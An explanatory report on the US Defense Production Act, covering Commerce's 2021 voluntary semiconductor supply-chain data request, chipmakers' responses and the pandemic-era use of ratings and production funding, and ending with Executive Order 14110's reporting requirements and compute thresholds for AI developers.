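In May 2021, Reuters' *Facing chips shortage, Biden may shelve blunt tool used in Covid fight* quoted a senior official on the main objection, that redirecting chips to carmakers "would result in fewer chips for others", including the makers of laptops and pacemakers. Many people in the car industry said privately that they did not expect the government to redirect chips.

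Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was also doubtful. On 20 May, after meeting chipmakers and their customers, she said that using the act to set priorities would be "a challenge" because it would affect so many sectors, according to Transport Topics' *US Seeks Sharing of Chip Supply Information to Ease Crunch*. In December she went further, concluding in an interview for Marketplace's *Easing the chip shortage means moving manufacturing to the U.S* (2021) that the government should not favour any industry. Medical device makers had told her that their chips were just as important as carmakers', and everyone seemed to agree only that video games mattered less.

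Ratings would also have reached only a small part of the supply. American factories had about 12% of the world's chipmaking capacity, and more than 80% of production was in Asia, where a rating has no legal force. Officials would also have had to connect private carmakers' orders to the national defense, and dividing chips among whole industries could have required the findings of scarcity and hardship in section 101(b). The administration appealed to Taiwan and other governments instead. By October, TSMC, the largest foundry, said it had increased its output of car chips and was giving carmakers some priority.

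Raimondo thought better information might help because buyers and suppliers did not trust each other. Suppliers told her that some customers were ordering two or three times what they needed and stockpiling the rest. Customers complained that suppliers promised one quantity and then offered half, as she recounted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House weighs invoking defense law over chip shortage* (2021).

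Customers' over-ordering and suppliers' reluctance to build factories could reinforce each other. Suppose a carmaker needs 100,000 chips but expects to receive only half of any order, so it orders 200,000. The supplier cannot tell whether the carmaker's needs have doubled. If many customers do the same, the supplier does not know how much real demand a new factory would serve and may put off building one. Two White House officials argued that the data could provide a "clear demand signal" and so attract investment in new capacity, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Biden Puts Semiconductor Supply Chains Under Microscope*.

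Commerce had already tried bringing the two sides together. Months of meetings produced little extra transparency, and many companies refused to give the government their business data.

### What Commerce asked

Commerce needed clearance from the White House budget office to collect the information, and it gave notice of its request for clearance on 15 September, according to the American Economic Association. On 23 September, Raimondo and the White House economic adviser Brian Deese met companies including TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The next day the department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021).

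The notice invited anyone to reply. Commerce was most interested in companies that took an active part in the supply chain, whether American or foreign. These included chip designers, manufacturers, packaging firms, distributors, suppliers of materials and equipment, and the companies that put chips into their products. It asked 13 questions of producers and their suppliers and distributors, and another 13 of buyers. The most important were about the same few subjects:

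| Subject | Questions for producers | Questions for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Typical and current stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming products, in days | Stocks of their main chips in 2019 and now, in days |
| Lead times | Time needed in 2019 and now, overall and for each stage of production | Waiting times for their main chips in 2019 and now |
| Demand | Products with the largest backlog, and the ratio of new orders to sales billed | How many chips they would buy over the next six months if they could, and how many they expected to get |
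| Trading partners | Top three customers for each backlogged product, with each one's share of sales | Share of orders placed through distributors, and details of any broken delivery promises |
| Output | Spare capacity, plans to expand, and how they divided scarce chips among customers | Production they had delayed, rejected or suspended |

The question about top customers was the most sensitive and the most useful for investigating hoarding. If a chipmaker reported selling a carmaker twice as many chips as in 2019, Commerce could compare that with the carmaker's own account of its purchases, stocks and production. Starting from the buyers' answers was harder, because the questions for buyers mentioned suppliers' identities only as one detail a company might give about a broken delivery promise.

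Companies had until 8 November, 45 days after publication, to upload a standard form to a public government website. A company with confidential information had to submit two versions. In one, it marked the confidential pages, explained why Commerce should not disclose them and cited the legal authority for withholding them. It left the confidential information out of the other version, which Commerce put online. The bureau also posted sample forms for a producer and a consumer.

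### A voluntary request, and the power behind the threat

Companies could legally ignore the request, and Commerce's notice did not mention the DPA, but Raimondo threatened to use it. On 23 September she said she had told industry representatives that she did not want to compel anyone, but that if they did not comply "they'll leave me no choice". On the day of the deadline she told Bloomberg that she hoped not to use the act, "but we will if we need to". In December she recalled telling chief executives plainly that the department would use the act if they did not send their data.

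It was unclear at first how Raimondo would use the act. The relevant power for collecting data was section 705, which President Biden later invoked for AI developers. Raimondo called the DPA "a pretty big stick", but Commerce had been using this part of it for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the department has done more than 60 industry assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, including a few after 2021. The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021 had also required Commerce to conduct a mandatory section 705 survey of the microelectronics industry, but the department did not complete the main data collection until 2023.

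A mandatory survey would have let companies leave out less. Bureau of Industry and Security regulations require everyone who receives a survey to answer it completely and on time, unless the bureau grants an exemption or extension. Giving only totals when the bureau asked for specifics counts as noncompliance. Companies cannot withhold information because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer, since the duty to answer overrides private contracts. If a company still refuses, the bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. Under the U.S. Code, the court can then punish continued refusal as contempt, in addition to the act's criminal penalties.

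Compulsion would also have given companies some protection. The bureau treats every answer to a mandatory survey as confidential, even if the company does not request it, so the act's restrictions on disclosure cover all of them. In 2021 Commerce promised to protect information that companies had marked correctly, and freedom of information law has an exemption for trade secrets. But because the department did not collect the answers under section 705, the act's criminal penalty for disclosure probably did not apply. A compelled company could have told its customers that it had no choice, and cited section 707 in its defense if they sued it in an American court.

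Section 705 is weaker against foreign companies. The bureau can exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, and only an American court with jurisdiction over the recipient can enforce a subpoena. Shepardson (2022), in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*, noted that Commerce could have compelled foreign chipmakers with American operations to answer. TSMC was building a factory in Arizona, and Samsung announced one in Texas. It is less certain that a court could have made them hand over customer records kept in Taiwan or South Korea. A packaging company in Malaysia with no American office could probably have ignored a survey, although outbreaks at plants in Malaysia and Vietnam were a main cause of the disruption that September.

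### How the chipmakers replied

TSMC objected first and most firmly. On 6 October its general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data". Three of its five largest customers were American, and Apple accounted for a quarter of its sales. Fang also said Commerce knew many companies were struggling with the questionnaire and was preparing guidance for them. United Microelectronics (UMC), a smaller Taiwanese foundry, said it would also protect its customers' non-public information.

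Other companies were more cooperative. In October a Commerce spokesperson said Intel, General Motors, the German chipmaker Infineon and South Korea's SK Hynix had indicated they would share the information, according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). TSMC also agreed to reply by the deadline, Verdict reported, but repeatedly said it would not identify its customers.

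TSMC filed three documents on 5 November, two of them confidential. The public one gave its revenue for 2019 and 2020 and the share of production for each type of chip. It left out customers' names, inventories and the main bottlenecks TSMC had faced, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). It also forecast 2021 sales of $56.6 billion, but TSMC had given investors a similar forecast a month earlier, the Taipei Times reported. TSMC said its response contained no customer-specific information, though nobody outside the company and Commerce could check the confidential documents.

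Samsung and SK Hynix also left out customer information. According to Asia Business Daily, Samsung excluded inventory volumes and marked its whole submission confidential, while SK Hynix gave minimal information and marked part of it confidential. Daum's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* reports that both companies grouped their sales by what the chips were used for instead of by customer.

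The American memory makers Micron and Western Digital filed before the deadline, as did UMC. The Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor withheld details of its backlog, product attributes and sales in the past month. The carmakers GM and BMW replied, but Hyundai and Kia reportedly decided not to after consulting the South Korean government.

Early counts of the replies varied widely. Reports on deadline day counted 23 companies. A day later, ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* counted 67, about 40 of them with public versions. Asia Business Daily counted 189 submissions. Some of the difference probably comes from counting documents instead of companies, since TSMC alone filed three. Commerce's final figure was more than 150 responses.

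### Why they withheld customer data, and what Commerce accepted

Samsung and Tower both cited contracts that barred them from disclosing customer information. This was a strong reason to refuse a voluntary request, because a company that broke a confidentiality agreement without being compelled to would have had little defence if the customer sued. Publicly traded companies also had to consider disclosure rules when answering questions about sales and expansion plans, according to The Nation's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021).

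The Korean companies also wanted to protect trade secrets, according to two people briefed on their plans (Lee and Yang, 2021, *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*). One source feared that a leak of all the data Commerce wanted would "undermine competition" and make it easy for clients to choose among suppliers (Competition Policy International, *South Korean Chip Makers Will Omit Handing Detailed Data To US*). For example, a customer that knew a chipmaker had large unsold stocks could demand a lower price.

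These omissions left a large gap because TSMC and Samsung, which did not identify their customers, had 52.9% and 17.3% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2021, or about 70% together. SK Hynix's omissions mattered less for the car shortage because it made memory chips, which were not among the types that Commerce later found to be scarcest.

Commerce had agreed to at least some of this. Samsung said it had left out customer information after consulting the department. ETNews reported that Commerce had softened its position and would accept figures for each industry instead of company-specific information such as customers' names. Such an answer would have been noncompliant under the bureau's rules if the survey had been mandatory and had asked for customers' names.

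Raimondo's threat probably raised the number of replies, because many companies had refused similar requests for months. But she also called the chief executives of all the major chip producers in the two weeks before the deadline, and Commerce offered confidentiality and gave way on customer data, so it is impossible to separate the effects of these steps. The threat did not make the largest foundries hand over customer data, which they had said they would never do.

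### Taiwan, South Korea and China

Taiwan's economy ministry said on 2 October that the island's chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. Alex Fai, a senior legislator in the opposition Kuomintang party, still asked whether TSMC could remain competitive if it supplied everything the United States wanted. An investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop the company from giving customers' names to foreign governments. Reuters (2021) reported that the government said it would back Taiwanese companies against any "unreasonable requests", but it let the companies decide how to reply. The economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said it would not be appropriate for her ministry even to know what they had submitted.

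South Korea's government was more involved. In early October, its trade ministry expressed concern about the request's scope. On 7 November, the day before the deadline, the finance ministry said it had coordinated "the level and content" of the submissions with the United States, according to eeNews Analog. Two days later, the industry minister, Moon Sung-wook, left for Washington to meet Raimondo. The two governments had also recently agreed to set up regular talks on semiconductors. South Korean companies could therefore leave out data with some confidence that their government had already discussed the omissions with Commerce.

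Chinese commentators saw the request as a threat to China, although no Chinese company was directly involved. Shen reports in *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others* that some called it hegemonic and that industry watchers feared the United States would use the data to choose targets for sanctions. They had in mind the recent case of the Chinese company Huawei, whose smartphone business was devastated when TSMC stopped making chips for it to comply with American sanctions.

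The bureau that collected the data also runs US export controls, and its deputy assistant secretary for export administration signed the notice. Commerce promised to protect confidential answers from disclosure, but it did not promise in the notice to keep them from its own export control staff. A list of TSMC's largest customers for each scarce chip could have been useful to those staff, but TSMC left out customers' names, which made its answers much less useful to them. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm Strategy Analytics, saw little threat in the data TSMC submitted and pointed out that the company already published its revenue from China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance*.

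Chinese state media nevertheless portrayed the replies as a surrender. CGTN titled its article *Top chip firms surrender to U.S. request in submitting data* (2021), though it reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had left out sensitive information. SemiWiki noted that state media blamed the Taiwanese government more than TSMC.

### The January 2022 findings

Commerce published its results on 25 January 2022. Nearly all the major chip producers had replied, as had companies in several industries that used chips. They confirmed that demand was well above supply, and they did not expect this to change within six months.

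For the chips that buyers listed as hardest to get, Commerce reported that median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, without a matching increase in supply. Raimondo rounded the increase up to 20% in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Buyers' median inventory of these chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. An outbreak or storm that closed a foreign chip factory for two or three weeks could therefore shut down an American plant that depended on it.

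Both figures show how severe the worst shortages were, but they are weak evidence about the chip market as a whole. Raimondo's statement gave the fall in inventory as if it applied to all chips, but Commerce had measured it only for the chips buyers found hardest to get, and stocks of those would naturally be low.

Raimondo also listed among the key findings that the vast majority of chip plants were running at more than 90% of capacity. The department's longer account of the results shows that its utilisation figures came from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, rather than from the replies. Commerce therefore did not need the questionnaire to learn that existing factories had little room to produce more.

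The most useful new information was about which chips were scarce. Engineers classify chips by "node", a manufacturing generation named after a length in nanometres (nm), with larger numbers generally meaning older technology. Commerce found the worst mismatches in three groups of mostly older chips:

- microcontrollers, the small processors that run devices such as car parts and medical equipment, at nodes including 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nm;
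- analog chips, used in power management and radio equipment, at nodes including 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800 nm;
- optoelectronic chips, used in sensors and switches, at nodes including 65, 110 and 180 nm.

Companies named factory capacity as the main bottleneck. They also reported shortages of materials, packaging capacity, and simple components such as capacitors and diodes.

These results support the official's warning in May that helping carmakers would hurt others. Carmakers and medical device makers both used the older logic chips that were in shortest supply. Giving carmakers priority for those chips could easily have created the kind of conflict that vaccine ratings caused for Tepezza.

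### Was anyone hoarding?

Raimondo said on deadline day that the government needed to find out "where are the chips going" and whether anyone was stockpiling them. In January she told reporters that the survey had shown no evidence of hoarding, according to Shepardson. Both she and TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had discussed hoarding as a serious possibility in the autumn, and Liu had said in October that it was making the shortage worse.

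The low inventories are evidence against hoarding, since a company with less than five days' supply of a chip has not stockpiled it. But the evidence covers only the companies that replied and the chips they found hardest to buy. A company that was hoarding had good reason not to answer a voluntary questionnaire, or to answer it vaguely. Brokers or distributors could also have held stocks, rather than the companies that used the chips.

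A customer can also order too much without hoarding. A carmaker that ordered twice what it needed and received half its order would have had no excess stock, but the order would still have misled the supplier. To detect this, Commerce needed to compare each customer's orders with its needs. Without customer names from the largest foundries, it could make only part of this comparison. In January it published findings on shortages and inventories, but none on how chipmakers divided their output among customers.

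Some companies reported unusually high prices for chips sold through brokers, especially chips used in cars and medical devices. Commerce said it would look into these claims. It did not name the chips or companies it suspected of price gouging, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Shortage Expected to Stretch Through 2022*.

The department described the quantity and quality of the information as high overall, but Raimondo said that "in a few instances" it had not received what it needed. It planned to approach individually the companies that had not replied or had given thin answers. Raimondo declined to name the companies that had failed to comply, and again said that she could use her legal authority. More than two months after the deadline, Commerce still had not used the DPA to compel an answer.

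### Would a mandatory survey have found more?

The mandatory survey Commerce completed in 2023 covered about 200 organizations, which accounted for substantially all chip sales in the United States and over 60% of sales worldwide, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. The voluntary request in 2021 had drawn more than 150 responses, including from nearly all the major producers. This suggests that the number of replies was not the voluntary request's main weakness, and that compulsion would have helped mostly by getting more complete answers from companies that replied anyway.

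Another mandatory survey shows that companies cannot always provide the information the government demands. In January 2024 Commerce began asking American companies whether their products contained older chips made by Chinese foundries. It received data from 97 companies that used chips, with nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue. Of these, 44% could not tell whether any of their products contained such chips. Many bought through distributors, and a finished chip often has no visible sign of which foundry made it. One company said that suppliers sometimes refused to share component details they considered proprietary.

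To limit the burden on companies, the bureau told them to report what they already knew and not to ask their suppliers for data to fill these gaps. A legal duty to answer can make a reluctant company share its records, but it cannot produce records the company never kept. In 2021 the foundries knew who their customers were, so compulsion could have revealed the missing customer names. It would have been less useful for tracing a chip from a distributor to the car or pacemaker it ended up in.

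### Did the request shorten the shortage?

The request could not increase chip production, and Commerce published its findings too late for them to explain the first improvements in supply. In early November, before Commerce had read most of the replies, there were already signs that the shortage had peaked, according to The Japan Times. In December Raimondo said that carmakers in Detroit were reporting improvement.

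Replying may have helped a little. Raimondo said that many companies that had at first hesitated to share details of their bottlenecks later told her that doing so had helped them spot areas for improvement. She also credited the administration's meetings with bringing about a partnership between Ford and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The partnership aimed to develop future chips and meet future demand, so it could not have done much for the cars Ford was trying to build that winter.

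Investment in new factories is a more plausible source of relief. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that chip companies would invest close to $150 billion in 2021, up from a previous record of no more than $115 billion. The companies made that year's investments before Commerce published any results, so the findings cannot have prompted them. Commerce expected some of the new capacity to begin operating in the second half of 2022, when most industry executives expected the shortage to start easing.

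A fall in demand could also end a shortage, even without better data. In September 2021 investors already worried that customers were panic-buying and would cut their orders sharply once they had enough. Commerce might have helped chipmakers prepare for such a fall by identifying inflated orders, but it lacked the customer data to do so.

Commerce wrote in January 2022 that the private sector was "best positioned" to deal with the immediate shortage, and it planned to work with companies on specific nodes over the following weeks. It used the findings mainly to press Congress for $52 billion to support American chip production. The Senate had approved that money in June 2021, three months before the request, and Congress enacted the subsidies in 2022. They came too late to help with this shortage. Intel, for example, announced a $20 billion project in Ohio four days before Commerce published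 its findings, and did not expect the factories to be running until 2025.

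## How quickly the powers worked, and what slowed them

Commerce published its chip findings 123 days after it asked for the data, by which time the shortage was already easing. Similarly, officials could sign a DPA order within days during the pandemic, but factories needed months to fill it.

| Action | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding ban | Executive order to list of covered supplies | 2 days |
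| Export rule | Trump's request to rule in force | 4 days |
| 3M respirators | Memorandum to settlement | 4 days |
| | Settlement to last of 166.5 million imports | about 3 months |
| GM ventilators | Memorandum to announced contract | 12 days |
| | Contract to first deliveries | about 1 week |
| | Contract to last of 30,000 | 145 days |
| Philips ventilators | First offer to signed contract | 14 days |
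| General Electric and Ford ventilators | Contract to last of 50,000 | about 20 weeks |
| N95 production | First federal awards to output above national demand | about 13 months |
| Merck vaccine plants | Agreement to first plant in use | 7 months |
| Nitrile gloves | First projects to planned output | up to 40 months (forecast) |
| Voluntary agreement | Start of work to first meeting | about 6 months |
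| Chip data request | Request to deadline for replies | 45 days |
| | Deadline to published findings | 78 days |

### Redirecting goods, expanding production and building plants

The government could redirect existing goods within days or weeks. In April 2020 HHS used the allocation power to make two American companies sell it face masks they had imported, according to GAO's June 2025 review. Because the masks already existed, HHS only had to find and pay for them. FEMA officials told GAO that the United States had previously used allocation orders only for raw materials, never for finished products. The 3M deal also began quickly but took three months to complete, because it redirected the company's continuing output rather than existing stock.

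Expanding production took months, even where a company already had a working design and a trained workforce. By September 2021, a year and a half into the pandemic, 19 of the 60 federally funded projects to expand medical production were complete, according to GAO. The Defense Department counts a project as complete once the company is producing at the agreed higher rate. It expected 29 more to be complete by September 2022 and the last 12 by September 2024. Some projects had started only in the summer of 2021, so these dates do not give an average completion time.

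New plants took years, and even refitting Merck's existing plant to fill vials took seven months. Most of the glove projects needed more work because the country had almost no glove industry to expand.

Defense Department officials told GAO that the presidential determination Title III normally requires takes 6 to 12 months. Trump waived this requirement, the source of the longest legal delay in the process, and the department announced its first mask awards 15 days later.

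Commerce's chip request was also quick compared with the department's compulsory surveys. Commerce officials told GAO that an industrial base assessment generally takes 12 to 24 months, which is three to six times as long as the chip request took. Much of the difference probably comes from how much the department asks and how thoroughly it checks the answers. For the chip request, it asked a short list of questions and accepted replies with important gaps.

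### When agencies placed their ratings

GAO counted 73 priority ratings on contracts and orders for the pandemic response between March 2020 and September 2021:

| Supplies | Mar–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 | Jul–Sep 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
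| Vaccines and treatments | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Diagnostics | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 73 |

Agencies placed 25 of the ratings by the end of June 2020, nearly all for medical supplies such as ventilators, respirators and goggles. They placed none for diagnostics until July, although FEMA's administrator had announced in March that the government would use the act to get test kits. After September 2020 they placed no more for medical supplies and concentrated on vaccines, treatments and tests.

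The count is a poor measure of how many suppliers each rating reached. GAO counted only the ratings that agencies placed themselves, but one rating on a vaccine contract could flow down to dozens of suppliers.

### Too few people who knew the act

In 2008, 12 years before the pandemic, GAO found that some agencies had no system or regulations for using Title I. It recommended that HHS, Homeland Security and three other departments consider approving programmes and rating contracts in advance for items they were likely to need in an emergency. The agencies later told GAO that they had procedures for this or were assessing them.

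HHS's contracting staff entered the pandemic with little experience of the DPA or training in how to use it. From March 2020 the department relied on Defense Department contracting teams to carry out its projects to expand production. HHS opened its own DPA office in June 2020, after signing all nine rated ventilator contracts, and opened an office for industrial expansion in September. A year later it still had not told GAO how many people worked in either office.

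FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees. During the response it received 26 more from the Defense Department, HHS and other parts of FEMA, but only some knew the act and many needed training. In its own January 2021 assessment, FEMA called the lack of trained, permanent supply chain staff a major operational gap.

The White House could make up for the staff shortage in a few cases. Trump approved the ventilator ratings himself, and his trade adviser negotiated with Philips. But they could not deal personally with every maker of gowns, filters and meltblown fabric, so the lack of staff probably did more harm to the supply of those goods than to the ventilator contracts.

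Money also moved slowly between agencies. HHS had much of the funding for new production and the Defense Department had the contracting staff, so HHS had to transfer the money under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another to do work for it. In June 2020 the Defense Department's acquisition chief told Congress that the department had struggled to complete these transfers in time. The two departments then worked out a procedure and recorded it in a handbook. All six companies that GAO interviewed about expansion funding reported difficulties with proposals, negotiations or invoices, but described them as minor.

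Agencies also kept poor records of their priority ratings. The federal contracts database had no field for a rating, and agencies did not have to report one, so nobody could use the database to find every rated contract or check which orders had arrived on time. In July 2021, the White House budget office created a web page to collect this information, but agencies had already placed at least 69 of the 73 ratings by then.

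FEMA began work on a voluntary agreement for medical supplies in April 2020 but did not hold the first meeting to implement it until October, partly because the Defense Production Act imposes minimum waiting periods, including one for the Attorney General's approval. In 2021, FEMA officials stressed that the agreement had given them contacts for the next emergency. In 2025, FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that it had come too late to have a meaningful effect and had duplicated other work.

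### Why the military system is faster

The Defense Department avoids many of these delays by using ratings routinely. Its share of the more than 2.5 million ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 works out to roughly 300,000 a year, which matches the Council on Foreign Relations' figure. By comparison, HHS averaged about one a month.

A military contracting officer does not have to decide whether an order deserves a rating, because officials have already approved the programmes and the Defense Department rates every procurement contract. The 50 programmes approved across the government as of March 2025 included the Strategic National Stockpile, so HHS could do something similar for supplies it knows it will need, though not for a new vaccine whose ingredients nobody has yet identified.

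Even the Defense Department is slow at Title III. Its investment programme runs through the Air Force, which limits the number of contracting staff available. The law also lets the DPA fund carry over no more than $750 million in unspent money from one year to the next, so when Congress provides a large sum late in the year, officials must commit it quickly, with less time to plan. Officials also told GAO that the office in charge lacked the expertise to make full use of loans.

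### What agencies have fixed since

HHS took over responsibility for its own Title III investments in December 2023. It made its first two in August and September 2024, totaling $26 million, to expand production of pharmaceutical ingredients. Officials found the presidential determination difficult and time-consuming, though they expected it to go faster next time.

FEMA, which coordinates the act across the government, set up a working group in late 2024 to look for shortages throughout American industry. Its officials had concluded that earlier industrial surveys were too narrow for FEMA to advise the President properly. But GAO found that FEMA had never collected lessons from the Defense Department's more than 30 years of Title III investments. One lesson was to make companies contribute some of their own money, which officials believed led to better results. Homeland Security agreed to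 collect these lessons and planned to have a second working group finish guidance on Title III by the end of May 2026.

Other weaknesses remained in 2025. FEMA's voluntary agreement was no longer active, according to GAO's testimony, and any replacement would face the same waiting periods unless Congress changed them. The act allows agencies to recruit a reserve of business executives who would join the government in an emergency. Such a reserve could have eased the shortage of expertise in 2020, but no agency established one between 2018 and 2024.

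Cecire (2025) argues in a military journal that the government has used the act inconsistently and coordinated it unevenly, and suggests a more permanent organisation within the executive branch. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve the DPA Modernization Act, which goes some way towards this. The bill would give the act's coordinating committee more authority, require agencies to report their strategies for using the DPA, and raise the fund's limit to $2 billion. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

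The bill could make preparation harder because it would let the President use the priorities power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. Trump's pandemic orders would have met that condition, but HHS might not be able to rate contracts before an emergency, a step GAO recommended in 2008.

Congress can also cause delay by letting the act expire, as it did in the autumn of 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of the act was also out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. A similar lapse in April 2020 would have stopped HHS from placing new ratings while it was signing its ventilator contracts.

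### How good is the evidence that the powers worked?

Most of the direct evidence comes from companies that benefited. GAO collected written answers from six vaccine manufacturers and interviewed representatives of six other companies that had rated contracts, federal money to expand production, or both. Most said ratings had helped them get materials sooner. GAO calls the sample nongeneralizable, so other companies' experiences may have differed. GAO had no comparison group of similar companies without ratings or federal money, and it did not seek out companies whose orders had been pushed back.

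GAO's 2025 review adds little on this point. GAO spoke to three industry associations and one company with a Title III investment. The company said that without the money, finding a source for an engine part would have taken more than twice as long. The Defense Department provided results for 74 of its 85 completed investments, and nearly two-thirds of those had "sustained" existing capacity. GAO can't tell whether the money made the difference without knowing how many of those companies would have kept producing anyway.

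Comparisons between companies are only slightly more informative. Philips reached a contract about as quickly as GM, though Trump ordered only GM to accept one, and Pfizer delivered nearly as many early vaccine doses as Moderna despite getting its rating more than three months later. But the companies differed in too many other ways for either comparison to isolate the act's effect.

A better study would compare delivery times for rated and unrated orders of the same product, from the same supplier, in the same month. Even then, the difference would overstate the benefit, because putting rated orders first delays the unrated ones. Suppose two customers would each have waited eight weeks for filters, and a rating cuts one customer's wait to four weeks and lengthens the other's to twelve. The rated order arrives eight weeks before the unrated one, but the rating has saved that customer only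 four weeks.

Suppliers' order books contain the dates needed to study whether ratings sped up deliveries, and by how much, and the government could use section 705 to demand them. Without those dates, the clearest evidence that ratings changed anything is that Catalent cancelled its customer Horizon's production slots for the drug Tepezza because it had to put vaccines first. The case shows that a rating could move one product ahead of another, but not how much sooner the vaccine arrived.

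### Did the government act too late?

Some members of Congress urged the Trump administration to use the act sooner. The strength of their case depends on the product.

Trump issued the GM memorandum nine days after invoking the act. Issuing it on the first day would have made little difference to the April peak. GM took 145 days from the contract to deliver all 30,000 ventilators, so HHS would have had to sign the contract in November 2019, before anyone had identified the disease, to have them all by mid-April.

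Ordering ventilators in January could have helped more. GM's contract scheduled the first 6,132 for delivery 54 days after HHS announced the contract. If HHS had placed the same order on 21 January, the day officials announced the first US case, those ventilators would have been due in mid-March. But GM might not have moved as fast in January, when it still had cars to build. HHS would have had a more realistic chance of getting ventilators early if it had accepted Philips's offer on 21 January to speed up its existing ventilator order.

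Delay probably did more harm where the government only had to redirect goods. FEMA's export rule took effect five weeks after the French and German restrictions. An earlier rule might have stopped some of American companies' March exports of air-purifying respirators, but it might also have brought retaliation sooner.

The government was also late in paying for new production. It made its largest gown awards in September 2020 and started its first glove projects in May 2021. Even if the glove projects had begun in March 2020 and taken as long as planned, the last would not have reached full output until summer 2023. To have gloves for an emergency, the government would have had to pay for the factories years beforehand.

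Trump defended the delay in issuing orders by saying that companies were already cooperating. GM, Philips and 3M had all begun to increase production before he issued orders about them. Waiting also gave officials time to learn what they needed, though even so they ordered more ventilators than they could use. These arguments are weaker as a defence of the delay in collecting information, because officials could have asked who made gowns, and what materials those companies needed, without compelling anyone to produce anything.

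### Did the act distort markets?

Free-market critics objected to using the act at all. Ortner (2020), writing for the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, argued in *Using the Defense Production Act to commandeer medical supplies manufacturing* that taking control of manufacturing would discourage production. The libertarian magazine Reason's *The Defense Production Act Has Become a License for Central Planning* extends the complaint to later presidents and notes that Trump at first hesitated to use the act.

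The act could discourage production in two ways. A company might avoid investing in emergency supplies if it expects the government to decide who gets them and to stop it from charging more for urgent orders. It might also lose regular customers once they learn that a rated order can displace theirs at any time, as happened to Horizon at Catalent.

Production of most of these goods rose in the short term. Monthly N95 output increased sixfold while the government was placing ratings on more than 800 million respirators, and Pfizer first refused a rating but later asked for one. Suppliers could still raise prices as long as they did not charge rated customers more than others. This does not rule out a later loss of investment, because GAO's figures would not show a company's decision not to build a factory.

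Spoehr (2020), in *Defense Production Act*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, defended the administration's decision to use the powers. Tirumala (2026), in *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, calls the act one of the government's most powerful and adaptable tools of industrial policy. Supporters can also point out that Chinese export prices had risen more than eightfold, so masks were going to whoever could pay rather than to the patients who needed them most. Under a rating, an official decides which buyer comes first, regardless of ability to pay. This is an improvement only if the official knows which need is greater, and officials often did not know this for vaccine inputs.

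The critics have a stronger case against subsidies in ordinary times. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a Hudson Institute report that favours better use of the act, finds that it has filled gaps in particular emergencies but had mixed results in strengthening the defense industry for the long term. One company used Title III money to make more swabs for COVID-19 tests, then closed a factory in late 2023 because demand had collapsed. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that experts were sceptical of the administration's claim in October 2026 that DPA money for refineries would lower fuel prices.

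Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested far more, about $30.4 billion, for fiscal year 2027 alone, including $6.8 billion for chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

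## Using the data-collection power on AI computing

Two years after Gina Raimondo threatened chipmakers with the DPA, President Biden told her department to use the act's data-collection power on AI companies. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing powerful AI models and from owners of large computing clusters.

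### What the order required

Developers had to report their current and planned training runs, in which a model learns from data, and how they protected those runs from attack. They had to report who owned and held each model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how they kept the weights secure. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways a model could do harm. The order listed several dangers to report on, including helping people make biological weapons, exploiting software flaws, and self-replicating.

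Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models on it.

Biden set initial thresholds and let Commerce replace them:

| Subject of the report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| AI model | more than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | more than 10²³ operations in training |
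| Computing cluster | capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of the maximum the same run would take 29 days. Nvidia's H100, then a leading accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations), performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster needed about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold. The network condition excluded buildings full of servers that could not work together on one model.

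The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model might be. But a company can estimate that amount before training starts, whereas it learns what the model can do only later.

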